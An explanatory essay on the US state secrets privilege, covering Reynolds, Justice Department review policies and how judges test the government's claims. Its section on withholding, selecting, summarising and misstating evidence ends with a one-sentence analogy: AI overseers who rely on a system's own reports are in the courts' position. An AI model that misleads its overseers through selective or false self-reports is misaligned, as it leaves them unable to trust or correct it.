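# The state secrets privilege and executive control over evidence in court

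## Why a court depends on the government for evidence against it

The state secrets privilege is a rule of evidence in United States law that lets the federal government keep evidence out of a civil lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Judges created the rule, and Congress has never enacted it. Its modern form comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit that three widows brought after an Air Force bomber crashed on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. According to *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), an overview for the research service of the US Congress, the government has since claimed the privilege in disputes with military contractors, employment cases, challenges to electronic surveillance and targeted killing, and suits over "extraordinary rendition", the transfer of terrorism suspects to other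 countries outside the normal legal process.

The government can step into a suit between two private parties and claim the privilege there. It can also claim the privilege as the defendant, asking the judge to keep secret a document that might prove the case against it. The government still does this. *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (Lidgett, 2026) reported in August that the government had invoked the privilege and defeated a suit accusing it of infringing a patent and a copyright on identification software.

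### How a civil case gathers facts

In a civil case, a plaintiff sues a defendant over rights or money, and nobody faces prison. American judges decide on the evidence the parties bring them and do not investigate for themselves. The parties get much of that evidence from each other before trial, through a process called discovery. U.S. Courts' *Discovery*, an entry in the federal courts' glossary, lists the usual tools. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness out of court while a reporter records the answers. Interrogatories are written questions to the other side, requests for admissions ask it to concede particular facts, and requests for documents ask it to produce documents from its files.

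Discovery matters most when one side holds all the records. A prisoner who says that guards beat him cannot simply copy the prison's incident reports. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2018), a federal trial court, therefore has a special rule for prisoners who sue without a lawyer over the use of force and a few similar wrongs. The defendants must hand over certain information and documents within 120 days, without waiting for a request. Anyone who sues a government department is in a similar position, because the department wrote the reports, employs the witnesses and controls the archive.

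Much of what a judge reads before trial comes in declarations, which are written statements signed under penalty of perjury and used in place of live testimony (they are called affidavits when the signer swears to them before an official). Declarations save time, but they give the opposing lawyer no chance to ask the witness what he left out, and the threat of a perjury charge deters false statements much better than it deters careful omissions.

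If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge may treat the disputed facts as proved in the other side's favour, under the rules that the Supreme Court quoted in *Reynolds*. These rules bind the government too. People can sue the United States for negligence only because Congress consented to such suits in the Tort Claims Act, which also applies the ordinary rules of civil procedure to them. A judge could therefore order a department to produce a file and rule against it if it refused, but only if the file was "not privileged", because the rule on documents was limited to such material.

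### What a privilege does

A privilege is a right to withhold evidence, even if it is true and would decide the case. Familiar privileges protect what a client tells a lawyer, what spouses tell each other in confidence, and answers that might incriminate a witness. These privileges sacrifice some accuracy in court to protect something considered more important, such as frank legal advice. Withholding privileged evidence is lawful, so a judge cannot punish it as she would defiance of an order. Someone must therefore decide whether a claim of privilege is valid, since a valid claim can change the outcome of the case.

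The state secrets privilege belongs to the government alone, so a private company can neither claim nor waive it. It is also stronger than most privileges. Elsea and Liu explain that once a court accepts the claim, the protection is absolute, and a judge will not order disclosure however much the plaintiff needs the evidence.

### Who decides what is secret

Most of the documents in these disputes are classified, meaning that an official has marked them as secret under a system that the President runs. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by Barack Obama, sets out the current system, which has three levels. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if exceptionally grave. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, foreign relations,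 and intelligence sources or methods, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The power to make a first decision to classify information belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads designated by the President, and officials to whom they delegate it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. Far more people apply markings than hold this power, because anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its markings forward, often using an agency's written guide. The office examined nine such guides that year and found some defect in eight. Three of them either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. Software may soon take over part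 of the work. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an October 2026 Pentagon memo orders a trial of AI-aided tools that could become the department's single reference for first decisions on classification.

No judge takes part in any of this. Obama's order does bar officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, to hide inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. But the means of enforcing that ban sit mostly inside the executive branch. An employee with authorised access who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it and may appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A plaintiff who has never seen the document has no such access, so this route is closed to her. (The government's own watchdogs concede that officials mark too much: the oversight office calls overclassification a longstanding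 problem, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) names it as a focus of the board's work.)

Classification is separate from privilege. A Secret stamp records an official's opinion that releasing a document would do harm, but whether the document stays out of a lawsuit is a question of evidence law, which the Supreme Court assigned to the judge in *Reynolds*. In practice, judges give the stamp weight because it shows that an official responsible for the subject expected damage, though it shows little about how carefully that official reviewed the document.

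### Reading in private

Judges have long settled disputes over privileged papers by reading the papers in private, without showing them to the public or to the party who wants them. This is called in camera review. A step in a case is ex parte if only one side is present or heard. Review is often both in camera and ex parte, but a judge might also read a disputed letter in camera after lawyers for both sides have argued in open court about what it probably contains. If a government lawyer instead gives the judge a secret declaration that the plaintiff's lawyer will never see, the review is both.

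American courts rely on the opposing lawyer to find mistakes in a document, ask damaging follow-up questions, and point out that a page seems to be missing. When a judge reads evidence ex parte, with only the government present, nobody in the room has both the knowledge and the motive to object. It helps that the judge can compare a report with the government's description of it, but she cannot see a report that nobody brought her.

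A judge may also fail to recognise a secret when she reads one. A maintenance date or a supplier's name can look unimportant but give a foreign engineer the information he wants. The government often makes this point through the mosaic theory, the argument that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when pieced together.

### The bind

A judge may have to see a document to know whether it is secret, but if it is, showing it to her already discloses it to one more person and perhaps to her staff. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court wrote that probing a claim of privilege too hard would reveal what the privilege exists to protect, but that "a complete abandonment of judicial control would lead to intolerable abuses". The Court was describing the privilege against self-incrimination, and it then applied the same reasoning to state secrets. A witness who had to prove that his answer would incriminate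 him would have to give the answer, but a court that accepted every such refusal on trust would soon hear no awkward testimony. With both privileges, the party making the claim knows whether it is honest and also gains from withholding the evidence.

The government has real reasons to keep some evidence out of court. After the Civil War, the estate of a Union spy sued for wages it said the government had promised him, a case that Elsea and Liu describe as the start of the doctrine. To hear the claim, a court would have had to establish that the man was a spy and what he had agreed to do. Later recruits would have learned that their own service might be revealed in court. In the long contract dispute between the government and General Dynamics, the evidence involved stealth technology, the methods that make aircraft hard to detect. Publishing those methods would help others build radar that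 can detect the aircraft. Disclosures like these harm people outside the lawsuit, and no later ruling can undo the harm.

Suppose an agency's own inspectors reported that mechanics had skipped a repair and that the aircraft then crashed. The families sue. The report names no source and describes no weapon, but it would cost the agency money and end some officials' careers. If the agency can keep it out of court by saying "national security", the families lose a case they should have won, and the same mechanics service the next crew's aircraft. The daughter of one of the men killed in the *Reynolds* crash later alleged something similar, that the accident report contained nothing about secret equipment, but the courts refused to reopen the case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, an advocacy piece from September 2026, argues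 that administrations of both parties have exploited excessive secrecy. That seems plausible on incentives alone. An official who claims too much secrecy suffers almost none of the resulting harm, while one who claims too little may get somebody killed, so even an honest official will lean towards claiming it.

The problem is harder because one file can contain both secrets and evidence against the government. An accident report might mention a secret radar on one page and a skipped repair on another. A judge who has read only the government's declaration would know that the report is said to contain a secret, which may be true, but would not know about the skipped repair.

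### Four ways to control what a court sees

A party that holds the evidence can shape a judge's view by withholding, selecting, summarising or misstating it, though people usually picture the problem as withholding. A remedy that works against one of these may do nothing against another. The agency in the crash case, with twenty documents in its file, could do any of the four.

An agency that withholds documents by claiming a privilege does so openly. The judge knows that something exists, even if she does not know what it contains, and she can ask about it, order the agency to produce it or read it in camera. An open refusal causes trouble, but it leaves her more aware of what she does not know than the other methods do.

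Selective disclosure is hard to notice. Suppose an agency gives a judge twelve of twenty documents. All twelve are genuine and contain nothing false, but together they may give a false picture. The judge can read them carefully in private without learning that the other eight exist. To find out, she needs a clue such as an index, a witness who remembers another report, or a reference in one document to a missing memo.

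When an agency summarises evidence, the judge reads the agency's description instead of the evidence itself. For example, an agency might declare that twenty documents discuss sensitive equipment when only one line in their three hundred pages does. The judge cannot tell from the summary what its author, who works for the defendant, left out as unimportant. A fair summary can still give a plaintiff facts that she would otherwise never get, but its value depends on whether someone other than the author can check it against the originals.

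Misstating covers any false statement to the court about what the evidence is or contains, whether deliberate or mistaken. The senior official who signs a declaration may be relying on a subordinate who misread the file, or on an earlier declaration that nobody checked, and the declaration alone doesn't show whether an error was deliberate. In camera review catches a misstatement if the judge asks for the document it describes. Otherwise the error tends to last until the original comes out some other way, which can take decades.

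The government can easily combine these methods. It may submit a declaration that summarises selected evidence, then claim privilege over the documents that would show the summary to be wrong.

People who oversee an AI system through its own reports depend on it in the same way. The last sections before the conclusion cover this.

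## Making the claim: United States v. Reynolds

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber left Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment on a flight to Orlando and back. An engine caught fire in the air, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including six crew members and three civilian observers. The observers were engineers whose private employers were helping to develop the equipment. In June 1949 their widows sued the United States in the federal trial court in Philadelphia, claiming that the Air Force had been negligent.

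The widows did not know why the plane had crashed, and the crash had destroyed much of the evidence. In *Brauner v. United States*, the trial judge, Kirkpatrick (1950), described how little the government had told them. It had handed over a mass of records about the plane's past performance and the pilots' service. But when the widows asked it to describe the trouble in detail, it answered with one sentence giving the altitude at which the pressure in one engine had dropped. Kirkpatrick remarked that the government, which had its own investigators' report, obviously knew more than this.

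The widows asked Kirkpatrick to order the Air Force to produce that report and the written statements three surviving crew members had given investigators. The government replied that the widows could find the survivors and question them. Kirkpatrick thought this a poor substitute. The survivors had had more than eighteen months to forget details. They were also soldiers under military authority, and he doubted that anyone would encourage them to volunteer facts showing the Air Force was at fault. And because a detail that seems trivial may be the clue to an air crash, a lawyer who had not read the statements would not know what to ask.

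The government also argued that the report was privileged, because people in the armed services will criticise themselves frankly only if their words stay inside the service. Kirkpatrick found no such privilege in the law. He noted that the government did not claim the papers contained state secrets, and on June 30, 1950 he ruled for the widows.

### The Air Force finds a second reason

The Secretary of the Air Force wrote to the judge on July 24 that handing over the report would not be in the public interest, because the Air Force collected and kept such reports only to prevent accidents. He did not mention the electronic equipment.

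Kirkpatrick agreed to hear the matter again, and on August 9 the Secretary filed a formal "Claim of Privilege". Much of it repeated the argument about preventing accidents, but he added that the plane had been on a secret mission with secret equipment aboard, and that disclosing anything about the mission or the plane's performance would harm his department. The judges who later reviewed the case quoted his description of the mission differently. Maris (1951), in the appeals court's opinion, *Reynolds v. United States*, quoted it as a "confidential mission", while Vinson (1953), in the Supreme Court's opinion, *U.S. v. Reynolds*, quoted it as a "highly secret mission". In the passages they quoted, the Secretary never stated that the accident report described the equipment.

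The Air Force's chief legal officer, the Judge Advocate General, went further in an affidavit. He swore that the Air Force could not release the papers without seriously hampering national security, flying safety and the development of secret military equipment. He also offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members at the government's expense. The men could refresh their memories from their own statements and testify about anything except classified matters.

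The timing looks bad for the Air Force, which gave a military reason only after the court rejected its safety argument. The delay has a partly innocent explanation, since the Secretary may not have looked at the case until late July. According to Maris, the Attorney General notified the Air Force of the ruling after learning of it himself. That doesn't explain why the Secretary's own letter omitted the military reason.

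Kirkpatrick accepted that a privilege for state secrets existed, but on September 21 he ordered the government to show him the papers so that he could decide whether disclosing them would reveal anything privileged. The government refused. On October 12 he imposed the ordinary penalty for disobeying a discovery order, treating the Air Force's negligence as proved and barring the government from contesting it. After a hearing on damages, the widows won judgment in February 1951.

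### The appeals court sides with the trial judge

The government's main argument on appeal was that a department head could withhold any record from a court whenever he thought the public interest required it, without review by a judge. It based this argument on a statute that let the head of each department make regulations about the custody and use of its records.

Judge Albert Maris, writing for a three-judge panel, rejected this argument. In the Tort Claims Act, Congress had made the United States liable in the same manner as a private individual. Private employers would also find it convenient to keep their accident investigations confidential, but the law does not let them. Maris also worried that a department allowed to withhold every accident report could easily go on to withhold records because they embarrassed its officials.

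Maris treated the military claim separately, and agreed that state secrets "have always been privileged from disclosure". He saw the dispute as one over who decides whether a document contains a state secret. The government said that the Secretary's word was final. Maris answered that a claim of privilege in a lawsuit is a legal question like any other, and that a judge should settle it by reading the papers in camera and ex parte. If the judge lacked the technical background to recognise a secret, the government could explain it in private. He reasoned that letting the Secretary decide would give a judge's job to one of the parties. He quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had asked why every subordinate in a department could know a secret that the presiding judge could not.

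Maris's ruling still left the government a way to protect the report. In criminal cases, courts had told prosecutors to disclose the relevant evidence or let the accused go free. Maris thought the Tort Claims Act gave the government a similar choice between obeying the judge's order and keeping the report secret, in which case the court would find the facts against it. He stressed that nobody had tried to hold the Secretary in contempt, which would have raised much harder constitutional questions. The only issue was whether the government or the widows would bear the financial loss if the report stayed secret.

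### What the Supreme Court required

The Supreme Court heard the case in October 1952 and reversed the judgment on March 9, 1953. Ballotpedia's *United States v. Reynolds et al* records the vote as 6 to 3, with Justices Black, Frankfurter and Jackson dissenting. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for the majority.

Vinson declined to decide whether department heads could withhold any paper they liked, or whether the Tort Claims Act had taken that power away. He based the decision on the words "not privileged" in the rule on producing documents. If the Secretary's claim was valid, Kirkpatrick had no power to demand the report and therefore could not punish the government for refusing. The judgment would then have made the government liable on terms to which Congress had never consented.

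Vinson's conditions for a valid claim are still the law. The government must make the claim, because the privilege belongs to it. The claim must be formal and come from the head of the department that controls the matter, "after actual personal consideration by that officer". Vinson added that the government should not invoke the privilege lightly and that the judge must decide whether the circumstances justify it.

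A judge has to consider secrecy only once the government makes a formal claim of privilege. Vinson agreed that Kirkpatrick's first order was proper, even though everyone already knew that the plane had been testing secret equipment, because no official had yet made a formal claim and the judge could not hold the report privileged without one. So a government lawyer who only remarks in court that a file is sensitive has not invoked the privilege, and discovery continues.

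Vinson did not explain why the claim must come from the head of the department, though he cited an English case in which the judges expected the minister to have read the documents himself. One reason may have been that a department head answers to the President and to Congress. He is also usually less involved in any mistake the file records than the officers named in it, and he has little time, which should limit the number of claims. But a busy official relies on subordinates, and "personal consideration" could mean reading the file or reading a one-page memo about it. Vinson never asked whether the Secretary had read the accident report.

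There are good reasons to let only the government claim or waive the privilege. For example, an airline might sue the maker of a faulty engine, and the maker might also sell engines to the Air Force. If the maker could claim the privilege, it could withhold its own test results without any official having judged that disclosing them would be dangerous. If it could waive the privilege, it could publish the Air Force's designs to get out of the lawsuit.

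Today the department head usually makes the claim in a signed declaration. In *Declaration of Secretary of State Marco Rubio*, Rubio (2025) resisted discovery in a suit by Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported to El Salvador. He opened in the standard way, declaring under penalty of perjury that he was the Secretary of State and head of his department, describing his role in foreign policy, and citing his personal knowledge as one basis for what followed. These opening statements matter legally because they show the judge that the right official is making the claim.

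### The formula of compromise

After a formal claim is made, the judge still has to decide whether to accept it. Vinson admitted that this was the hard part, and he borrowed a solution from the privilege against self-incrimination. Some judges had once taken a witness's bare refusal to answer as conclusive, and others had wanted the witness to tell the judge privately what he was hiding. The courts settled on what Vinson called a "formula of compromise", in which the judge looks at the question and its setting. If she is satisfied that an answer might be dangerous, she accepts the refusal and probes no further.

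Under the reasonable danger test for military secrets, a judge should accept the claim of privilege if she is satisfied, from all the circumstances, that there is a reasonable danger the evidence would expose military matters that must stay secret for national security. In that case she should not insist on reading the evidence, even alone in her chambers.

How closely a judge should examine the government's claim depends on how much the other side needs the evidence. If the need is strong, she should not accept the claim lightly. But once she accepts it, the privilege is absolute, however strong the need. If the need is doubtful, a formal claim made in circumstances like those in *Reynolds* is enough.

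Vinson saw nothing to suggest that the electronic equipment had helped cause the crash, so the widows could have used the surviving crew's testimony to prove what went wrong with the engine without touching on anything secret. Because they had turned down the offer of that testimony, he considered their need for the report "dubious" and held that the judge should have accepted the formal claim without demanding to see the report. He also pointed out that the plane had gone up to test secret electronics while the country was preparing vigorously for its defence, and concluded that the report might well refer to the equipment.

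I do not think the argument about the crew holds up well.

The Court had not read the report, so it could not know what the investigators thought about the equipment. Kirkpatrick had already explained why questioning soldiers long after the event would not replace their original statements, and Vinson did not answer him. Maris had added that the survivors' testimony was no substitute for the investigators' findings. Also, if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the pages on the cause of the fire should have been easy to separate from any pages on the equipment. Maris had approved Kirkpatrick's plan to rule on particular parts of the documents, but Vinson did not discuss releasing part of the report.

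The majority's case is stronger on other points. In March 1953 the United States was still fighting in Korea, and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb less than four years earlier. Nobody disputed that the flight had carried secret equipment, and the lower courts had accepted that a privilege for military secrets existed. Requiring a judge to read the papers in every case would have sent disputed military documents to trial judges all over the country, even when the plaintiffs could prove their case another way. Vinson also refused the government the power it most wanted, warning that judges could not surrender control of evidence "to the caprice of executive officers". He reasonably distinguished criminal cases, in which a government that chooses to prosecute someone has a duty to see justice done, from this one, in which the government was a defendant that had consented to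 be sued only on certain terms.

The dissenters wrote one sentence, saying that they agreed in substance with Maris, who thought a judge could read the report at little risk. That seems right for this report, since employees of private companies had been on the plane working with the equipment. It is less obvious for a file that names a living spy, where each additional reader adds real risk. But Vinson left judges free to read documents in private, telling them only not to do so automatically. He then applied that advice to a case in which reading the document would have been useful and carried little risk.

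The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, and the widows settled. They received $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded, according to a petition described in Inside the Air Force (2003). ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* recounts that the accident report turned out to contain evidence of negligence and no secrets.

### The Justice Department's own screening

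Under Vinson's conditions, the department that wants the secrecy decides whether to make a claim. In September 2009, after public criticism of how the government was using the privilege, Attorney General Eric Holder added a check inside the executive branch. The Justice Department's lawyers represent other departments in court, so they can refuse to defend a claim.

Under the Justice Department's *Policies and Procedures Governing Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2009), the department will defend a claim of the privilege only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "significant harm" to national defence or foreign relations. Classification alone is not enough, because officials may mark a document Confidential if they expect disclosure to cause only damage. Unclassified information can qualify if the harm would be significant. The department also undertook to claim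 the privilege no more broadly than necessary, and to seek dismissal only when nothing less would protect the secret.

Holder ruled out claims made to conceal violations of the law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of harmless information. These limits closely follow the ban on improper classification in the President's order. Because they concern only the purpose of a claim, an honest claim over a file that contains both a secret and evidence of negligence can still keep that evidence out of court.

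A proposed claim passes through several hands:

1. The agency submits a detailed declaration, from someone with personal knowledge, that describes the information, the harm and why disclosure would cause it.
2. The Assistant Attorney General in charge of the lawsuit evaluates that evidence personally and makes a written recommendation.
3. The State Secrets Review Committee, a group of senior Justice Department officials, decides whether the claim is warranted and advises the Deputy Attorney General.
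4. The Deputy Attorney General makes a recommendation to the Attorney General, who must approve the claim personally.

The committee must consult the agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence before it recommends against a claim, but before recommending in favour it consults them only as it thinks necessary. This difference makes some sense, since wrongly releasing a secret is irreversible. But it makes opposing a claim more work than supporting one, and no one in the process represents the plaintiff.

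Holder also planned for cases in which a valid claim would stop a court from hearing credible allegations of government wrongdoing. The Justice Department would refer those allegations to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The department would also report periodically to the oversight committees of Congress on every case in which it invoked the privilege and explain why.

Attorney General Merrick Garland reaffirmed all this in the Justice Department's *Supplement to Policies and Procedures Governing Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2022). He required the agency head to submit a declaration to the Justice Department, and an expert to add a more detailed one if the agency head's is too thin. The department should normally receive the request 40 days before the government needs to make the claim in court, and the Attorney General should have at least ten days to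 decide. Agencies must keep checking that the claim is still justified as the lawsuit continues. Before the government defends a claim on appeal, the agency head has to confirm that it still meets the standard. This continuing review is probably Garland's most useful addition, since some cases last a decade or more.

### How the policy has worked

An early test of the new state secrets policy came within weeks, in *Shubert*, a suit over government surveillance. *New State Secrets Policy Yields Familiar Result* (Aftergood, 2009) reported Holder's statement that the reviewers had specifically looked for a way to let the case proceed without the classified information. They still decided to assert the privilege and asked the court to end the whole case. One such outcome proves little, because the claim may have been sound and an outsider cannot tell.

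In some cases the official who claims the privilege is also the final reviewer of the claim. When Muslims in California sued the Federal Bureau of Investigation for spying on them, Attorney General Eric Holder had to make the claim because the bureau is part of the Justice Department. He asserted the privilege in an August 2011 declaration, which the Federation of American Scientists includes in its collection of court papers. Under his own policy, Holder also had to approve the government's defence of the claim.

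The Justice Department sent Congress its first report under its state secrets policy in April 2011. The next month, the Brennan Center for Justice and 25 other groups and individuals were urging the department to carry out the policy, according to the center's *After Supreme Court Rejects State Secrets Case, Groups Urge DOJ to Implement* (2011). *Secrecy About Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2018) found that no further report had followed. A senior official told senators in 2014 that he believed another was coming soon, but four years later Aftergood's organisation reported that the department had found none in response to a records request. Congress could have demanded a report at any time but had not. Senators Bob Menendez and Cory Booker later pressed Attorney General Garland about the promised reports in a letter published by Vote Smart. Garland's supplement to the 2009 policy reaffirmed it but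 set no schedule for the reports.

The government made a prominent claim in March 2025, in a suit over flights that carried Venezuelan migrants out of the country. In its *Notice Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (2025), the Justice Department refused to give the judge any more information, relying on declarations by the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security. Attorney General Pam Bondi had also signed one, according to KIOS's *What is the 'state secrets privilege' invoked by the Trump administration?* (2025). The notice came six days after the judge's March 18 order, so the 40-day timetable could not apply. Garland had allowed exceptions for urgent cases and for deadlines set by a court. Under Holder's policy, the deputy attorney general has the duty of advising on such claims, but Todd Blanche, who held that post, was hardly a detached reviewer. He told the court that he was directly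 involved in "Cabinet-level discussions" about invoking the privilege, according to NOTUS's *A New Court Filing Shows How Serious the White House Is About*.

Whether the policy still binds the department's lawyers in late 2026 is uncertain. The department has not publicly withdrawn, replaced or confirmed it. In August 2025, the Justice Department's web page of past memoranda, *Office of the Attorney General Documents*, still included Garland's supplement. But it also included his October 2022 memorandum protecting journalists' records, a policy Bondi had rescinded in April 2025, according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*. A memorandum's presence on the page is therefore weak evidence that it is still in force. The rescission also shows how easily a new Attorney General can drop a predecessor's policy. The power to approve claims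 now belongs to Blanche, who took office as Attorney General in August, according to Truthout's *DOJ Expands Executive Privilege to Include Trump's Talks With Private Citizens* (2026).

When Holder released his policy, FAS objected that the policy kept the decision inside the executive branch, and contrasted it with the interagency panel on classification appeals, which often overrules the agencies. After Garland's supplement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center made a similar point in *AG Garland Issues New Guidelines for Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2022), writing that without legislation the privilege remained a threat to accountability.

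Both Attorneys General wrote that their policies create no rights enforceable against the government. If an Attorney General skipped the review committee or approved a claim to spare a colleague embarrassment, a plaintiff could not ask the judge to reject the claim for violating the policy. She could still argue that the claim fails Vinson's conditions because the wrong official made it or never considered the matter personally. Those conditions bind the government whatever its internal policy, but they do not help her if the department head considered the matter, signed the declaration and got the facts wrong.

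## Testing the claim: what the judge asks and what the judge reads

Once the right official has made the claim, the judge must decide whether to believe it. She can accept the declaration as it stands, ask for a fuller one, read the documents herself, or separate the secret parts from the rest. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court told judges to test the claim no further than they need to.

### The reasonable danger test

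Elsea and Liu explain that under the reasonable danger test from *Reynolds*, the government has to persuade the judge of the danger to national security but need not prove that harm will follow. In *Ellsberg v. Mitchell* (1983), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Harry Edwards listed the harms that count, including weaker defences, exposed intelligence methods and damaged relations with foreign governments.

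The test concerns only the effects of disclosure. A judge who suspects that a wiretap was illegal must still uphold the privilege if revealing the wiretap would endanger national security.

The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, as Vinson had said. Edwards wrote that she should also defer more readily the more plausible and serious the danger looks in the circumstances. Someone suing over a secret wiretap usually needs the evidence much more than the Supreme Court thought the *Reynolds* widows did, because only the government knows whom it tapped.

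The litigant's need for the evidence affects only how closely the judge examines the government's claim, because the privilege is absolute once she accepts the claim. A balancing rule would require her to weigh a family's compensation against the safety of agents and air crews. Under such a rule, the government could also never promise a source secrecy, since a judge might later decide that a lawsuit mattered more.

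Judge Royce Lamberth followed the rule to its logical conclusion in a 2004 decision described in *SEALED v. SEALED* (Aftergood, 2006). Richard Horn, a former federal drug agent, alleged that the government had illegally tapped his phone in Burma. He asked Lamberth to use the procedures that let criminal courts handle classified evidence. Lamberth answered that the privilege would then no longer be absolute and dismissed the case.

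This rule makes the first decision very important. "Reasonable danger" is a fairly low threshold, and if a modest risk meets it, a plaintiff who cannot win without the evidence loses. If the judge wrongly accepts the claim, the plaintiff's need for the evidence, however strong, cannot correct the mistake.

### Taking the official's word

If the judge accepts the declaration, no one new sees the secret information. The official who signed it also has access to experts who know what a foreign government could do with that information. If the plaintiff can prove her case another way, the judge has little reason to take a greater risk of disclosure.

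The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) shows how little a declaration may need to contain to support a privilege claim. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their international messages. The Secretary of Defense stated in a public affidavit that confirming whose messages the agency had acquired would reveal its capabilities and severely jeopardise its work. Judge Robb wrote for the appeals court that the affidavit would have been enough in most cases.

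A judge who relies on such a statement learns only what its author chose to include, and the author may not have considered the matter carefully. In *Ellsberg*, Edwards quoted the evidence scholar McCormick, who wrote that cautious subordinates recommend secrecy and a busy department head probably approves what looks like a minor matter. Attorney General Richard Kleindienst, who made the first privilege claim in that case, was also one of the defendants.

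### Asking for a fuller explanation

The plaintiffs in *Ellsberg* were the defendants in the "Pentagon Papers" prosecution, which concerned the leak of a secret history of the Vietnam War, and their lawyers and advisers. During the prosecution they learned that the government had listened to some of them without a warrant, and they sued. Kleindienst and a later Attorney General, Griffin Bell, publicly claimed only that releasing the details would prejudice the "national interest". The Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense gave no public explanation, and their reasons went to the judge in secret.

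The plaintiffs did not know what the government was withholding, so they could complain only that it had withheld "too much". The appeals judges read all the secret papers and worked out the detailed questions themselves. They agreed with nearly all of the government's claim. But the government had insisted that an Attorney General authorised every wiretap while refusing to give names, and the judges found no reason for this refusal in the secret file. The government's lawyer conceded the point at oral argument. The court ordered disclosure of the names in 1983, ten years after Kleindienst's claim.

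Edwards thought a proper public explanation would probably have exposed this gap much earlier. If the government gives its reasons publicly, the plaintiff's lawyer can attack them, and the judge knows what to look for in the secret papers. So where a claim needs close examination, he required the government to make it on the public record before the judge reads the requested material in private. The government must also describe the injuries it fears and explain how disclosure would cause them, or say why that explanation would itself be dangerous.

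Edwards asked the government for only as much public detail as was practicable. If a full public defence were required every time, a government lawyer who feared losing the whole claim might reveal too much. His standard leaves the government a good deal of room, because the government makes the first judgment about what is practicable.

A judge can ask for the fuller explanation in secret. The official can name the equipment or the foreign partner, and the judge can question him. In *Halkin*, the trial judge refused to let the plaintiffs question the Secretary of Defense in person. He also rejected their written questions, because he thought answering them would reveal the secret itself, and wrote his own. When the plaintiffs followed up, the agency's director replied in a secret affidavit and his deputy testified to the judge alone.

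The plaintiffs' lawyers offered to take part under a protective order, which limits what lawyers may do with information. The appeals court refused, reasoning that such an order cannot prevent an accidental leak or repair the damage. Edwards later gave a harsher reason, that a lawyer's duty to his client would make his promise of secrecy harder to keep. Excluding the lawyers leaves the judge questioning an expert witness on a subject she does not know, with nobody to suggest questions. The government may also resist giving a fuller explanation, as it did in the suit over Kilmar Abrego Garcia's deportation.

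### Reading the documents

Reading the documents lets the judge compare them with the government's description. In some cases this has changed the result.

Gulet Mohamed challenged the constitutionality of the no-fly list, the government's list of people it bars from flying. According to Aftergood (2014, *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*), the government moved to dismiss the suit in May 2014, and Attorney General Eric Holder formally claimed the state secrets privilege. In August, Judge Anthony Trenga ordered the government to give him the documents for in camera review. The government asked him to reconsider, then complied. On October 30 he refused to dismiss the case.

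Trenga found the government's explanation insufficient so far, without ruling that the documents were harmless, and thought that a different privilege, for law enforcement information, might cover some of them. More importantly, he saw that neither side needed the documents to argue whether the list's procedures were fair. He wrote that the state secrets privilege was "a judicially created rule of evidence" and did not make the government immune from suit. A judge who had read only Holder's declaration would have had trouble seeing how little the documents mattered to the case.

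Aftergood first reported this as the only refusal of its kind, then corrected himself. Another judge had rejected a CIA claim in a 2003 employment case, though that plaintiff's suit was eventually dismissed. Appeals judges in Chicago had also questioned a claim in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Brown*. After reading the disputed material privately, they so doubted that it contained secrets that they thought the claim might fail if the plaintiffs needed the evidence. They also found that much of the material had little to do with the plaintiffs' case.

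In a prominent recent order, issued on September 30, 2026, a federal judge in New York required the government to show him a secret Justice Department memo that the Trump administration uses to justify lethal strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a press release from one of the plaintiffs, reports that the government has until October 14 to let him read it. He also ordered the government to say who had seen the memo and how they had used it. Those details matter because the government says the memo is closely held advice to the President, which the judge cannot verify from the text alone. He had already rejected two other grounds for withholding it, finding that the Defense Department treated the memo as its effective law on the strikes.

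This order came from a suit under the Freedom of Information Act, not a state secrets case. The Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and go to court if they refuse. Congress expressly authorised judges in these suits to examine the records in camera. Since 1974, it has also directed them to decide for themselves whether an agency classified a record properly. Judges in *Reynolds* cases have no such statute, and the Supreme Court has told them not to read the papers automatically.

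Judge David Bazelon thought this difference was absurd. When the appeals court declined to rehear *Halkin*, he objected that a curious member of the public could get a more searching review than someone who needed the same record to prove a violation of her rights. He predicted that plaintiffs would file information requests alongside their lawsuits. The boat strikes have led to both kinds of case, since two families from Trinidad and Tobago are also suing over a strike that killed their relatives. If the government claimed the state secrets privilege against them, they would face the narrower review.

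Even when the judge reads the material in private, she depends on what the government brings her. If the file is enormous, she may have to read only a sample, as judges have done with classified files in criminal cases.

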